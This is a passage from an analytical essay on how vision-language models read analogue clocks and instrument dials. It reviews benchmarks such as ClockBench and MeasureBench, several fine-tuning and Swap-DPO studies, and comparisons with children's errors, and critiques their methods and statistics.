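The impossible clocks might explain part of this. GPT-5 Chat had 59 correct answers and GPT-5 High had 20. If Chat rejected all 37 impossible clocks, it read only 22 valid ones correctly, so its lead could come almost entirely from saying "invalid" more often. The Qwen gap is too large to explain this way, because the Instruct version must have read at least 34 valid clocks correctly, and the Thinking version had only 26 correct answers of any kind.

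That still doesn't show that reasoning made Qwen worse, because the two versions also had different training. A plausible explanation is that the model reasons in text. If it starts by writing that the short hand points at the eight, it builds on that sentence, right or wrong, and writing more doesn't correct an initial misreading of the image. ClockBench offers a related hypothesis, that reading clocks requires reasoning in visual space rather than in text. Nobody has tested either idea on these clocks.

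Evidence from a similar task suggests that the effect of longer reasoning depends on the model. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on charts of the kind opticians use, asking which way each of 61 symbols pointed. Switching from the fast mode to the thinking mode raised Grok's accuracy from 64.1% to 96.6% and Gemini's from 43.0% to 64.4%. Claude's barely changed, and GPT's fell from 97.0% to 93.3%. On ClockBench itself, GPT-5.4 beat all earlier models with 50.6% in its high reasoning setting, so long reasoning is at least compatible with better clock reading.

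### Are the clocks too strange, and is the test too secret?

A common complaint about ClockBench is that its clocks are unusual. Mirrored dials and oddly arranged numerals are rare in daily life and presumably in training data, so a low score might only show that the images were unfamiliar to the models. The results give this some support. At launch, the models averaged 3.2% on clocks with Roman numerals and did better on standard dials with Arabic ones. They did best, at 23.6%, on clocks with only an hour hand, though the wide tolerance for error helped there.

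The test is meant to include unfamiliar pictures, because a reader who has the concept should be able to work out a mirrored dial, and five people mostly did. Unfamiliarity would be a serious objection if models read ordinary clocks well and failed only on the odd ones, but the evidence suggests that most models also read ordinary clocks poorly. The whole-hour clocks in *Lost in Time*, for example, were very ordinary. On the everyday photographs that Choi and colleagues collected, several models without extra training may have done no better at reading the hour than if they had given the same answer every time.

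Those models are old or small, but a more recent one also struggled on a different test. Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro computer-rendered clocks with the angle and lighting unaltered. Its answer was within one minute of the correct time on 22.0% of them and within five minutes on 41.0%, with an average error of 63 minutes. Someone who could recognise only quarter-hours would come within five minutes on 73% of evenly spread times. When the researchers changed both the viewpoint and the lighting, Gemini's scores fell to 13.6% and 25.4%. The difficulty extends to other dials in MeasureBench, the set of instruments that includes the ammeter GPT-5 misread.

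The same models would score higher on a test with more ordinary dials, so 66.7% is the accuracy on Safar's mixture of faces and shouldn't be taken as the accuracy on ordinary kitchen clocks. Scores from different tests can't be joined into a trend for the same reason, since the difference may come from the pictures. The Decoder makes this kind of comparison when it cites an earlier study, in which GPT-4o got 54.8% on dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges, and takes the lower ClockBench scores as a sign that clock reading hadn't improved much.

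Critics also complain about secrecy. Safar publishes a small sample with code but keeps the full set private so that companies can't train on it, so outsiders can't check the answer key, see how many faces are hard for anyone to read, or find out whether the models' remaining errors are on valid clocks or impossible ones. Separate scores for valid and impossible clocks would show which, without revealing any pictures. The set is also less private than it seems, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the pictures to the company that runs it.

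Readers can check the main finding without trusting Safar, because *Lost in Time* published its clocks and found errors at least as bad in models from a few months earlier. The score history is harder to check because no other clock test has followed the best models from late 2025 to late 2026.

### When models read clocks for researchers

By late 2026, some researchers trusted vision-language models enough to use them to read clocks. Two studies had the models read clocks in AI-generated pictures, and the results seem to conflict.

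*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) used two AI models to read each generated clock picture separately. One was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the other was a Claude model, Opus 5.5 in the main study and Sonnet 5.5 in a replication. Neither reader was given the requested time or the name of the generator that drew the picture. The readers reported where the shorter and longer hands pointed, and a script sorted each dial into a class such as "correct", "10:10", "hands swapped" or "other error". A dial counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the requested time and the hour hand was within 0.6 of an hour.

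The two readers put 96.0% of the dials in the same class in the main study and 97.3% in the replication. If both had assigned classes at random in the proportions found for the newest generators, they would have agreed on only about 30%. A third model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, settled most of the disagreements, and Cazzaniga decided the last 20 dials himself.

The two readers agree on 96% of the dials, so they can both be right on at most 96%, but they could in principle both be wrong on all of them. To estimate accuracy from agreement, one has to assume that the readers make their mistakes independently and rarely make the same one. Then, if each is right with probability $a$, they agree about $a^2$ of the time, and $a^2 = 0.96$ gives $a \approx 0.98$. But the assumption is doubtful for models that learned from similar pictures. If both tend to read an unclear dial as 10:10, they will agree even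 when that reading is wrong. Cazzaniga acknowledges that agreement isn't accuracy and that no human has yet checked a random sample of the dials on which the readers agreed.

The classes are also broad. If a clock should show 2:35 and one reader reports 4:00 while the other reports 8:50, both readings fall under "other error" and count as agreement. All three times that Cazzaniga requested, 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, are multiples of five minutes, so rounding to the nearest numeral would not reduce a reader's accuracy on a well-drawn clock.

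Güzelant and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting a drawing as correct only if both hands were read as being within 6° of the requested positions, which is one minute for the minute hand. On quarter-hours, the generator scored 71.8% when GPT-5.6 read the drawings, 63.1% when Claude Opus 5 read them, and 77.7% when the small network of Yang and colleagues did. On the less regular times, whose minutes were never multiples of five, the score was almost unchanged with the network's readings, at 77.6%, but fell to 50.7% with GPT-5.6's and 46.7% with Claude Opus 5's.

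The drop could mean that the generator draws irregular times badly, or that the two large models read them badly. The small network's result favours the second explanation. None of the readers knew the requested time, and a random wrong reading would match it to within a minute about once in 240 tries. The small network scored 77.6%, so roughly that share of the drawings must have been right, unless its errors somehow followed the request. On that estimate, GPT-5.6 misread about a third of the correct drawings and Claude Opus 5 about two-fifths. The small network's errors could follow the request if a drawing has two similar hands, because it and the generator both learned from synthetic clocks, and it may tend to tell the hands apart in the way that matches the requested time.

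Rounding would explain only part of the drop. A model that always rounds to the nearest five minutes reads every quarter-hour perfectly, but at 3:17 it answers 3:15, which is two minutes off. If the irregular minutes were evenly spread, it would get half of them wrong. But rounding would add at most about 5° to the error averaged over the two hands, and the errors rose by about 7° for GPT-5.6 and 10° for Claude Opus 5, so some readings must have been off by much more than rounding would cause.

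The test conditions may also have lowered the large models' scores. The researchers asked for only the time, capped the output at 512 tokens for GPT-5.6 and 1,024 for Claude, and counted missing answers as wrong. If irregular times made the models reason for longer, the cap could have cut off some answers. Cazzaniga used newer models, ran GPT-6.1 Sol at high reasoning effort, and let the Claude models enlarge part of a picture when the hands were hard to tell apart.

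The two studies are compatible. The best models of late 2026 can probably read the position of the hands to within a few minutes on most clear dials, and their immediate predecessors often failed when asked for the exact minute. The small network did better at reading the exact minute with pictures only 224 pixels wide, which suggests that image size wasn't the obstacle. But it can only pick one of 720 valid times, so it can't report that a clock is impossible.

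## What do the mistakes on clocks reveal?

A score doesn't show why a reading was wrong. A model that reads 7:45 as 8:45 may have misjudged where the hour hand points, or seen the hand correctly and named the wrong hour. Fu and colleagues published enough detail about GPT-4.1's errors to tell some of these causes apart, and their figures support a narrower conclusion than the one they drew.

### Thin hands and distorted dials

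Fu and colleagues first found that GPT-4o consistently failed to read their computer-drawn clocks. After they fine-tuned it on some of the clocks, it fairly accurately read clocks in the same style that showed times it had not seen. The clocks have second hands, so a dial can show 43,200 different times, and the model can't have stored an answer for each. It had learned something that carried over from one time to another, even if that was only a way of blending similar pictures.

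GPT-4.1 could read these clocks without extra training, so the researchers tested it on two other styles. One had a dial distorted like Salvador Dalí's melting watches, and the other had thinner hands with arrowheads. The model read 150 random times in each style. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 300 other clocks in each style and tested it again.

| Clock style | Average error before | Average error after | Reduction |
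|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 232 s (3.9 min) | 34 s (0.6 min) | 85% |
| Distorted dial | 1,381 s (23 min) | 784 s (13 min) | 43% |
| Thin, arrow-tipped hands | 3,727 s (62 min) | 2,894 s (48 min) | 22% |

The model had already seen the altered clocks during fine-tuning. The 300 samples came "from each of the datasets", and the public description of the training pictures, posted by migonsa in *Analog Clocks Combinations Dataset for Finetuning*, lists all three styles. The last row of the table shows that the model was still 48 minutes out on average after 300 examples with exactly these hands. Fu and colleagues conclude that it "struggles to effectively transfer previously learned patterns to other types of clocks", but this result doesn't show a failure to transfer to an unfamiliar style.

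That is a poor result by Chollet's standard of efficiency. But 300 pictures is a small training set for a neural network, and the experiment doesn't show what 30,000 would do. IPTC (2026), the Madrid research centre where some of the researchers work, presents the study as evidence that more data and larger models don't necessarily bring deeper conceptual understanding. The study didn't vary model size or the amount of training data, so it can't support that claim.

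### When the model swaps the hands

The researchers sorted GPT-4.1's 150 readings of clocks with altered hands by whether the model had confused the hands' functions. It confused them on 45 clocks and read 99 without confusing them, and the researchers left out six unclear cases. Its average error was 10,089 seconds (about two hours and 48 minutes) when it confused the hands and 882 seconds (about 15 minutes) when it didn't. The 45 clocks therefore account for about four-fifths of the total error. The model never confused the hands' functions on normal clocks.

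The researchers almost certainly measured each error the shorter way round the dial, though the paper doesn't say so. A swapped reading has almost no relation to the true time, so over many clocks the average error should be about 10,800 seconds if measured round the dial and 14,400 by plain subtraction. With only 45 clocks, an average as low as 10,089 seconds would be unusual by plain subtraction but ordinary if measured round the dial.

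According to migonsa, the altered hands all have the same thickness, so the thickness cue that Fu and colleagues suspect GPT-4.1 of using was missing rather than misleading. The model confused the hour and minute hands on 31% of the clocks that the researchers could classify. A reader with no way to tell them apart would do so on half, so the model must have been using some other cue, probably length, but not reliably. On the clocks where it confused the two hands, its average error on the second hand was also larger, at 24.9° against 4.8° on the rest. Swapping the hour and minute hands wouldn't cause that, so it probably mixed up all three hands on some clocks.

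A reader could catch these swaps by trying both assignments and keeping the one with the smaller mismatch between the hands, but only with good enough sight. Under the correct assignment, the apparent mismatch is roughly the reader's own error in locating the hour hand, because an error on the minute hand counts only a twelfth as much. Under the wrong assignment, the apparent mismatch is equally likely to be any size from 0° to 15°. If the average error on the hour hand is $\bar e$ degrees, and individual errors stay below 15°, the reader chooses correctly with probability

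$$P = 1 - \frac{\bar e}{15}.$$

For the check to be right nine times in ten, the reader's average error must be 1.5° or less. In the single-hand control, GPT-4.1's average error was 6.5° on the normal hand, at which the check works 57% of the time, and 8.1° on the altered hand, at which it is no better than chance. Even if that control understated the model's accuracy, its errors would have to be several times smaller for the check to be of much use. With errors this large, a model that perfectly understood how the hands move together would still have made many of these swaps, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4.1 lacks the rule.

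### Getting the hour wrong

Fu and colleagues also report an average error in degrees for each hand. The hour-hand averages all fit total errors of a whole number of hours, at 30° per hour. The average of 2.4° on the 150 normal clocks gives a total of 360°, or exactly 12 hours, and the average of 84.0° on the 45 confused clocks gives exactly 126 hours. It seems that the researchers compared the hour the model named with the correct hour and counted 30° for each hour of difference. If so, the 2.4° doesn't measure how accurately the model read the hand's direction, and it isn't comparable with the 6.5° from the single-hand control.

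On the 150 normal clocks, the model's minutes were off by only 1.6° on average, about a quarter of a minute. Its hours were off by 12 in total, which could mean that it gave a neighbouring hour on 12 clocks. Nine or ten full-hour errors would produce almost all of the average error of 232 seconds. The rest may have been small errors close to the hour, such as reading 3:59 as 4:00. On the 99 altered clocks without a swap, the hours were off by 24 in total, which again accounts for nearly all of the error.

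Fu and colleagues attribute every error on the normal clocks to misjudging a hand's direction. But a reader who uses both hands can get the hour right without seeing the hour hand precisely. If the minute hand shows 45 minutes, the hour hand can be in only 12 positions, spaced 30° apart, so a reader who misjudges its direction by less than 15° can still identify the correct position. A reader who uses only the hour hand has to judge which side of a numeral it is on, and with an average error of $\bar e$ degrees will name the wrong hour with a probability of about $\bar e/30$.

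For the altered hand's average error of 8.1°, this calculation predicts slips on 27% of clocks, close to the 24 in 99 (24%) observed. GPT-4.1 may therefore have been reading the two hands separately on those clocks. For the normal hand's 6.5°, it predicts 22%, well above the 12 in 150 (8%) observed. On the familiar style, the model either saw the hour hand better than the single-hand control suggests or made some use of the minute hand to choose the hour. This is an inference from averages, and a few very large errors in seeing the hand's position could also produce the slips. Still, a wrong hour with accurate minutes is better evidence of a problem with the rule than a swap, because applying the rule would correct the hour even for a reader with fairly poor sight.

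The fine-tuning results fit this distinction. After training, the model named the correct hour on all 150 normal clocks. On the 99 altered clocks where it hadn't swapped the hands, the total hour error fell from 24 hours to 15, while the minute error grew slightly. On the 45 clocks where it had swapped them, the average error fell only to 7,937 seconds. The researchers seem to have grouped the clocks by the model's readings before training, since the group sizes didn't change. If a swap still added as much error as before, the model was still swapping the hands on about three-quarters of those 45 clocks.

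GPT-4.1 was 23 minutes out on distorted dials and 15 minutes out on altered clocks when it told the hands apart, whereas guessing would put it 180 minutes out. What it had learned therefore carried over to both altered styles, though badly, so it can't have just stored a separate answer for each picture. Fu and colleagues' claim that it relied on memorised patterns is more plausible if it means that the model relied on how clock hands usually look. But a model that had learned only part of the rule for reading clocks, and that perceived the images poorly, would make many of the same errors.

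GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and newer ones still make large mistakes about the hour. *Time Wizard* compares a model trained to read clocks with commercial models on 200 clock photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum reasoning effort, got the hour right on 68.5% of them, with an average error of 65 minutes. Claude Opus 5 got it right on 31.0%, with an average error of 141 minutes. Given those averages, the readings with a wrong hour must have been more than three hours out on average, so most of them can't have been one-hour slips. They look more like swaps or guesses. The results come from the trained model's own developers, who had an interest in how it compared.

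### What happens on simpler gauges

A model reading a speedometer or pressure gauge with one pointer doesn't have to tell hands apart. If models misread many clocks because they see poorly, they should have trouble with these instruments too. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, the paper that introduced MeasureBench, tested 18 models on 2,442 pictures of instruments, about half of them photographs and half synthetic. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the photographs and 26.3% of the synthetic pictures correctly. It correctly read 80.2% of the digital displays in the photographs but only 31.5% of the dials. Dials with one needle and few marks were generally easier than clocks and water meters, which have several needles.

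Most models named the right unit more than 90% of the time, so they usually recognised the kind of instrument. They also seemed to know how to read it. One electricity meter in the tests has five small dials, and neighbouring dials turn in opposite directions. Three models correctly described how to read it, then misread almost every pointer. When the researchers added step-by-step instructions to the prompt, Gemini's accuracy on the photographs rose by 1.6 percentage points and GPT-5's by 0.1. If the models had simply not known the procedure, the instructions should have helped much more.

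Enlarging the language model didn't help either. The 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which have vision encoders of the same size, scored 14.6%, 11.7% and 14.5% on the photographs. This suggests that the visual part limits performance, although the encoders' size alone doesn't show what information they pass on.

The researchers also tested two older systems that programmers had designed to find a gauge, locate its pointer and marks, and calculate the value by a fixed procedure. On dial meters that suited them, one got 8.5% of the photographs right. The other got the number right on 4.2% of the photographs and on none of the synthetic pictures. A system with the rule built in can therefore score lower than models that may not have learned it, because it can't find the pointer in an unfamiliar picture.

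Correct answers can hide errors too. Gemini misjudged the divisions on a measuring cylinder, made a second mistake that cancelled the first, and gave the right volume. The researchers say they saw this often, so some of the correct answers are no better evidence of understanding than the wrong ones.

### Answers of 10:10 and round numbers

Some errors have little to do with the position of the hands. MeasureBench deliberately excluded clocks showing 10:10 from its photographs, but GPT-5 answered "10:10" for 20.3% of the clock photographs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 11.9%. On synthetic clocks, with times spread evenly, the rates fell to 6.3% and 3.3%, though Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave this answer for half of them. The models probably answer "10:10" so often because advertisers usually set watches to that time, which also affects the clocks that image generators draw.

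The training penalty encourages this kind of answer. When a model can't determine where the hands point, its penalty is lowest if it gives the most probability to the times most common in its training data. An answer of 10:10 shows that little or no information from the hands reached that output. It doesn't show what the model would have done with clearer information, so it isn't good evidence that the model lacks the rule.

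A model can rarely answer 10:10 and still read instruments poorly. Llama 4 Maverick answered 10:10 to fewer than 1% of the clock photographs, yet it read only 12.2% of all the instrument photographs correctly. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic instruments with evenly spread readings. Its share of 10:10 answers on clock photographs fell from 23.7% to 3.4%, but its accuracy across all the instrument photographs rose only from 14.6% to 19.7%.

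On other instruments, the Qwen model's answers clustered at multiples of ten, although the correct readings were spread fairly evenly. The researchers think the model's expectations about language favour round numbers over what is in the picture. Rounding could also be a sensible response if the model can't read the pointer precisely. Both explanations would produce the same clustering, so separating them would require comparing each round answer with its picture, to see whether the model answers 50 only when the pointer is nearby, at 47 for example, or wherever the pointer is.

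### Shorter pointers and coloured hands

*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks and Why That's Important* (2026) describes tests that an independent blogger ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. They distinguish more clearly between seeing a clock and applying the rule for reading it. The tests are informal and small, nobody has reviewed them, and the post credits Opus 4.7, which was one of the models tested, as a co-author. Their design is still worth describing because each test changes one part of the task and is meant to keep the rest easy.

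The first test replaces the clock with a half-circle that has the letters A to S around its edge, ten degrees apart. A pointer starts at the centre, and the model has to say which letter it indicates. The pointer either reaches the letters or stops at three-quarters or half of that distance. The blogger used 37 angles and showed each picture to each model five times.

| Pointer length | Opus 4.7 correct | Sonnet 4.6 correct |
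|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 94% |
| Three-quarters | 51% | 47% |
| Half | 53% | 27% |

In this task, which has no hours and no hands to swap, the models had trouble following the direction of a line that stopped short of the labels. With half-length pointers, Opus sometimes chose the opposite end of the scale. The hour hand on most clocks also stops short of the numerals, so the same weakness could explain some wrong hours.

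If the short hour hand explained all the mistakes, clocks with two long hands should be easy to read. The blogger drew clocks showing ten times, with both hands reaching the numerals, and gave each picture to each model five times. Each model got 29 of the 50 readings right. The long hands fixed some errors and caused others, because the longer hour hand was easier to follow but harder to tell from the minute hand. For example, Opus had read 3:00 correctly with the shorter hour hand, but now read it as 12:15 all five times.

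The blogger then made the hour hand red and the minute hand blue, and told the models which was which. Swaps almost disappeared, and Sonnet's score rose to 43 out of 50 and Opus's to 38. Most of the remaining errors were on times when the hour hand was approaching the next numeral. Both models read 7:45 as 8:45 and 11:40 as 12:40, and Sonnet read 5:50 as 6:50 in three of five attempts.

Poor eyesight probably doesn't explain these errors. At 7:45 the hour hand is 7.5° before the eight, while at 8:45 it would be 22.5° past the eight, close to the nine. Even a reader who could see only that the hour hand was near the eight could rule out 8:45, because the minute hand shows 45 minutes. In the half-circle test, Opus was never more than 5° off with a full-length pointer, so it could probably see the 30° difference between the two hour-hand positions, if a coloured clock hand is about as easy for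 it to follow.

When asked, the models could explain that an hour hand three-quarters of the way from seven to eight means 7:45, but they didn't apply this rule to the picture. Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar failure in models that could define a rhyme scheme but then broke it. The blogger therefore added a reminder to the prompt that the hour is the last numeral the hour hand passed. Opus then read 11:40 correctly in all five attempts, up from one, and Sonnet did the same with 5:50, up from two. But both models now read 1:15 as 12:15 every time. Overall accuracy fell from 86% to 82% for Sonnet and rose from 76% to 80% for Opus, a difference of only two readings each.

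As with 7:45, the minute hand could have ruled out the error on 1:15. At 12:15 the hour hand would be just past the twelve, but in the picture it was just past the one. The models seem to have treated the reminder as an instruction to choose an earlier numeral, without checking that choice against the minutes. These errors are the best evidence in these studies of a rule that a model can state but doesn't use. But the test used only ten different times, and running the same picture five times mostly shows how consistent a model is. A stronger test would use coloured hands on several hundred times and check whether slips become more common as the hour hand nears the next numeral.

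### Do children make the same mistakes?

Children who are learning to tell the time also get the hour wrong. *Clock Reading*, a study of 725 pupils in eight Flemish primary schools, sorted their errors by type. Among first-graders without difficulties in mathematics, 38% of errors came from attending to only one hand or taking both numbers from it, such as reading quarter past ten as "quarter past three". This error was much less common from the third grade on. By the sixth grade, the largest category was miscounting or imprecision, at 44% of errors. It includes reading half past eleven as half past ten, a one-hour error like those the models make.

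Pupils rarely swapped the hands. On its own, this mistake made up at most 7% of errors in any grade. It appeared more often together with another mistake, but all such combinations made up at most 13% of errors among pupils without difficulties in mathematics and 23% among those with them. Still, *The Correlation between Residual Primitive Reflexes and Clock Reading Difficulties*, a pilot study, reports that some children with less mature motor development find the hands hard to tell apart.

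Children also place the hour hand less accurately than the minute hand. Earnest, Gonzales and Plant found this in *Time as a Measure*, when they asked 48 pupils in the second and fourth grades to set a clock to given times. Some pupils simply matched the numbers in the time to numerals on the dial. A child who does this for 7:45 might put the hour hand exactly on the seven, as if it stayed there until eight o'clock. A Durham thesis, *An examination of how children read the time*, found that 120 pupils aged six to nine read analogue clocks much less well than digital ones. They did even worse at setting the hands, so reading a clock and setting one are partly separate skills in children too.

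If children and models make the same error, the clock itself may be part of the cause. A dial uses one set of numerals for two scales, and the hour hand spends nearly all its time between numerals. Anyone who hasn't understood that the two hands' movements are linked can easily name the wrong hour, so a one-hour error isn't a sign of a failing unique to machines. Still, we would say that a child who regularly reads 7:45 as 8:45 hasn't finished learning to tell the time, and the same standard seems fair for a model.

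A child and a model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. The child may have miscounted, for example, while the model may have named the nearest numeral. Researchers could tell these causes apart by changing the task and seeing whether the error goes away, but nobody has given children the red and blue clocks or the clocks with hands of equal thickness. Swaps may have been rare in the Flemish study only because its clocks had hands that were easy to tell apart.

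The percentages are also hard to compare because children can decline to answer. Blank answers made up 40% of the errors among Flemish second-graders without difficulties in mathematics. A model almost always gives a time, so some of its least accurate readings may be on questions that a child would have left blank.

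## Does more training turn the pattern into a concept?

Extra training nearly always helps a network read clocks like those in its training pictures. Whether it also helps with other clocks depends on what the new pictures add. Yang and colleagues provide the best step-by-step record. In 2021 they built a system that could only read clocks, and they measured the effect of each addition to its training.

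### A reader built for clocks

The system works in three steps. An off-the-shelf detector finds the clock and crops the picture around it. A second network estimates eight numbers that describe how the camera's angle has distorted the dial, and software uses them to redraw the dial as if seen from straight ahead, with the twelve at the top. A third network picks one of 720 times. The designers therefore built in the knowledge themselves that a dial is flat, has a top, and can show only 720 times when read to the minute.

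The researchers didn't build the arithmetic of clock hands into the third network. Its outputs for 3:14 and 3:15 are separate labels, no closer together than those for 3:14 and 9:40. The researchers also tried having it output the time as a number, so that a near miss would be penalized less than a large error, but this version correctly read at most 5.4% of the clocks in COCO photographs, compared with 59.6% for the version with separate labels. They suspect that the penalty for near misses was too small for the network to learn precision. A program that looked for the hands by detecting edges and straight lines, with no training, correctly read 9.7%.

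The table shows how accuracy on COCO photographs rose as the researchers added to the training.

| Training | Photographs read correctly |
|---|---|
| Plain drawn clocks | 12.2% |
| Adding blur and colour changes | 16.3% |
| Adding tilted views | 47.8% |
| Adding shadows and stray lines | 57.9% |
| Adding the network that straightens the dial | 59.6% |
| Adding one round of video | 73.9% |
| Adding five rounds of video | 82.9% |

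Tilted examples added 31.5 points, and the component designed to handle tilt added only another 1.7. Most of the system's ability to handle different viewing angles therefore came from the examples rather than from its design.

The videos were 3,443 unlabelled time-lapse recordings of clocks. The network read every frame, and software plotted the readings in order. On a working clock, the correct readings form a straight line that wraps round from 11:59 to 12:00. The software drew lines through random pairs of readings and kept the line with the most other readings within three minutes of it. If more than 70% of the readings fitted, the software moved the stray ones onto the line and added the frames to the training pictures. The number of videos that passed this check rose from 1,670 after the first round to 2,511 after the fifth, with the network retrained each time.

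The check can catch swapped hands even without labels showing which hand is which. If the network swaps them throughout a video, it reads the minute hand as the hour hand, so its readings jump ahead by an hour every five minutes instead of climbing steadily. Such a video would rarely pass. A constant error gets through, because readings that are an hour late in every frame still form a straight line.

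By the end, the network had been trained on about 1.5 million video frames and millions of drawn clocks. It still did not use the hour hand's position when the hands looked alike. It also failed on dials that run backwards, 24-hour dials, and a clock whose hands were those of a cartoon character. Training had made it much better at reading ordinary clocks but had not given it a rule it could adapt to unusual ones.

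### Five thousand synthetic clocks

Fu and colleagues followed their preprint on GPT-4.1 with an article in *IEEE Internet Computing*. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*, which relays the summary in Stanford's AI Index, reports that models fine-tuned on 5,000 synthetic pictures improved only on familiar formats and still failed on distorted dials and thinner hands.

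That agrees with the preprint, but VentureBeat gives no scores, and the test clocks it lists (black dials, Roman numerals, arrows for hands) are those of *Lost in Time*, so its summary may combine two studies. VentureBeat also doesn't report whether the 5,000 pictures included distorted dials and thin hands. If they didn't, the models failed to transfer what they had learned, but if they did, as in the preprint, the result means only that 5,000 pictures weren't enough.

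A failed fine-tune is weak evidence that a model can't learn a task, because the result can depend heavily on the training settings. *Time Wizard* fine-tuned a small model, with 450 million parameters, on 2,796 photographs of clocks and tried several settings. After a run of five passes through the photographs, the model read 60.5% of the development clocks to within a minute. After a separate run of three passes with the same peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), it read 1.5%. The longer run raised the learning rate more gradually and lowered it more slowly, which seems to have made the difference.

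The final version read 59.0% of 200 test clocks to within a minute, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 61.5%. It answers without writing out any reasoning, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used more than 3,000 tokens per clock. The result is good evidence that a small model can learn to read clocks in photographs. But the test photographs came from the same pool as the training ones, and the developer didn't test drawn or rendered clocks, so the result doesn't show whether the model can read other kinds of clocks.

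### Photographs and swapped answers

Choi and colleagues also trained three open vision-language models, in two stages, on pictures of real scenes. Their collection, TickTockVQA, has 7,236 training pictures and 5,247 test pictures. At least two of the researchers labelled each picture independently and settled any disagreement by discussion.

In the first stage, they fine-tuned each model on the photographs and the correct times. In the second, which they call Swap-DPO, they had the fine-tuned model read its own training pictures and made a pair of answers for each, the correct time $y_w$ and a wrong time $y_l$. The wrong time was the model's own reading if it was off by more than two minutes, and otherwise the time that results from swapping the hands. They dropped pairs less than about five minutes apart, since the model would learn little from them, and kept 7,187.

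DPO stands for direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. For a picture $x$, the penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The penalty falls when the correct time gains probability relative to the wrong one, and the constant $\beta$, which Choi and colleagues set to 0.3, controls how strongly the penalty responds to that change. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this method directly penalizes a particular mistake.

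| Model | Before training | After the photographs | After Swap-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 1.4% | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.1% | 34.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.0% | 20.3% | 23.1% |

Llama's accuracy rose by 44.8 points, 44.4 of them from the photographs. Swap-DPO added the other 0.4, or about 23 of the 5,247 test clocks, which could easily be chance. Qwen gained more from Swap-DPO, and a control suggests that the gain was real. When the researchers used random wrong times in the pairs, Qwen reached only 20.6%.

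There is less evidence that Swap-DPO stopped the models from swapping the hands. On average across the three models, the share of test clocks read correctly only if swapped readings counted fell from 2.55% to 2.28%. For Llama it fell from 2.32% to 2.26%, and with random wrong times it was lower still, at 2.06%. Choi and colleagues print ten examples of swaps that the second stage corrected, but only five fit their own formula for a swap. One of the others is 6:30 read as 12:30, although swapping the hands at 6:30 gives about 6:32. Their claim that the method "substantially mitigates" confusion between the hands is too strong.

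The prompts in both training and testing described the hour hand as short and thick and the minute hand as long and thin, which makes it even harder to tell what the models learned. A model that followed this description would misread a clock with a thick minute hand. It could also lower the Swap-DPO penalty by getting better at judging thickness and length, without checking whether the hour hand's position fits the minutes.

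The gain from the photographs is still transfer, because the test pictures came from different collections and showed different scenes. But the gain was uneven, and Llama's final accuracy was 62.7% on illustrated clocks and 28.0% on wristwatches, and 48.2% on dials with Arabic numerals but 36.2% on dials without any. The number of examples doesn't explain the differences. The collection has more than four times as many wall clocks as illustrated ones, yet Llama read only 50.6% of the wall clocks correctly. Illustrated clocks may be easier because they are usually flat, clear and seen from the front.

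Choi and colleagues didn't hold back particular times or styles of hand from training, or test the trained models on impossible clocks, other instruments or drawing. They also didn't check whether the models had lost other abilities. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) fine-tunes models on five skills, including clock reading, and uses eight other benchmarks to check for effects on other abilities. Those benchmarks cover areas such as charts, documents and science questions, so they can show whether a model keeps its old abilities, but not whether it can read a new kind of dial.

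### Drawn clocks against photographs

The same researchers also trained Llama and Qwen only on synthetic clocks. They made one set of clocks with a slightly modified version of Yang and colleagues' drawing program, and the other by using an image generator to turn drawn clocks into realistic pictures. They gave all the models the same test on photographs.

| Training pictures | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
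|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| Drawn clocks | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Realistic synthetic clocks | 23.0% | 14.8% |
| Photographs | 45.8% | 20.3% |

Both models learned something from drawings that worked on photographs. Choi and colleagues suggest that the realistic clocks did worse than the drawn ones because the generator moved the hands slightly, but the realistic clocks did worse only with Qwen and did a little better with Llama.

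Both models improved more after training on about 7,000 photographs than after training on the much larger synthetic sets. They may have learned more of the general skill from the photographs, or the photographs may just have looked more like the test. Llama gained far more from the photographs than Qwen did, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

The researchers trained Qwen on sets of drawn clocks of different sizes to test whether more examples would improve its accuracy. It scored 7.1% with 12,000 clocks, 10.6% with 50,000, 17.6% with 100,000 and 18.3% with a million, and they conclude that the benefit levels off after 100,000. However, all four measures reported for the million-clock model, including hour accuracy and average error, are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for a Qwen model trained on drawn clocks when swapped readings count as correct. Unless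 this is a coincidence, the million-clock results were scored more leniently or contain a copying error. The benefit may still level off, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

### Does reinforcement learning teach the rule?

All these models learned through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on correct answers. Reinforcement learning instead grades the model's own attempts, so it can strengthen any method that leads to a right answer. Swap-DPO falls between the two, since it penalises wrong answers but uses a fixed list of answer pairs.

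*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case that the choice of training method matters. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes the experiments, which used an 11-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 vision model. In GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the values of four playing cards by arithmetic to make a target number, normally 24. In V-IRL, it has to follow directions through city streets and recognise landmarks on the way. Both tasks have versions with pictures and in text only.

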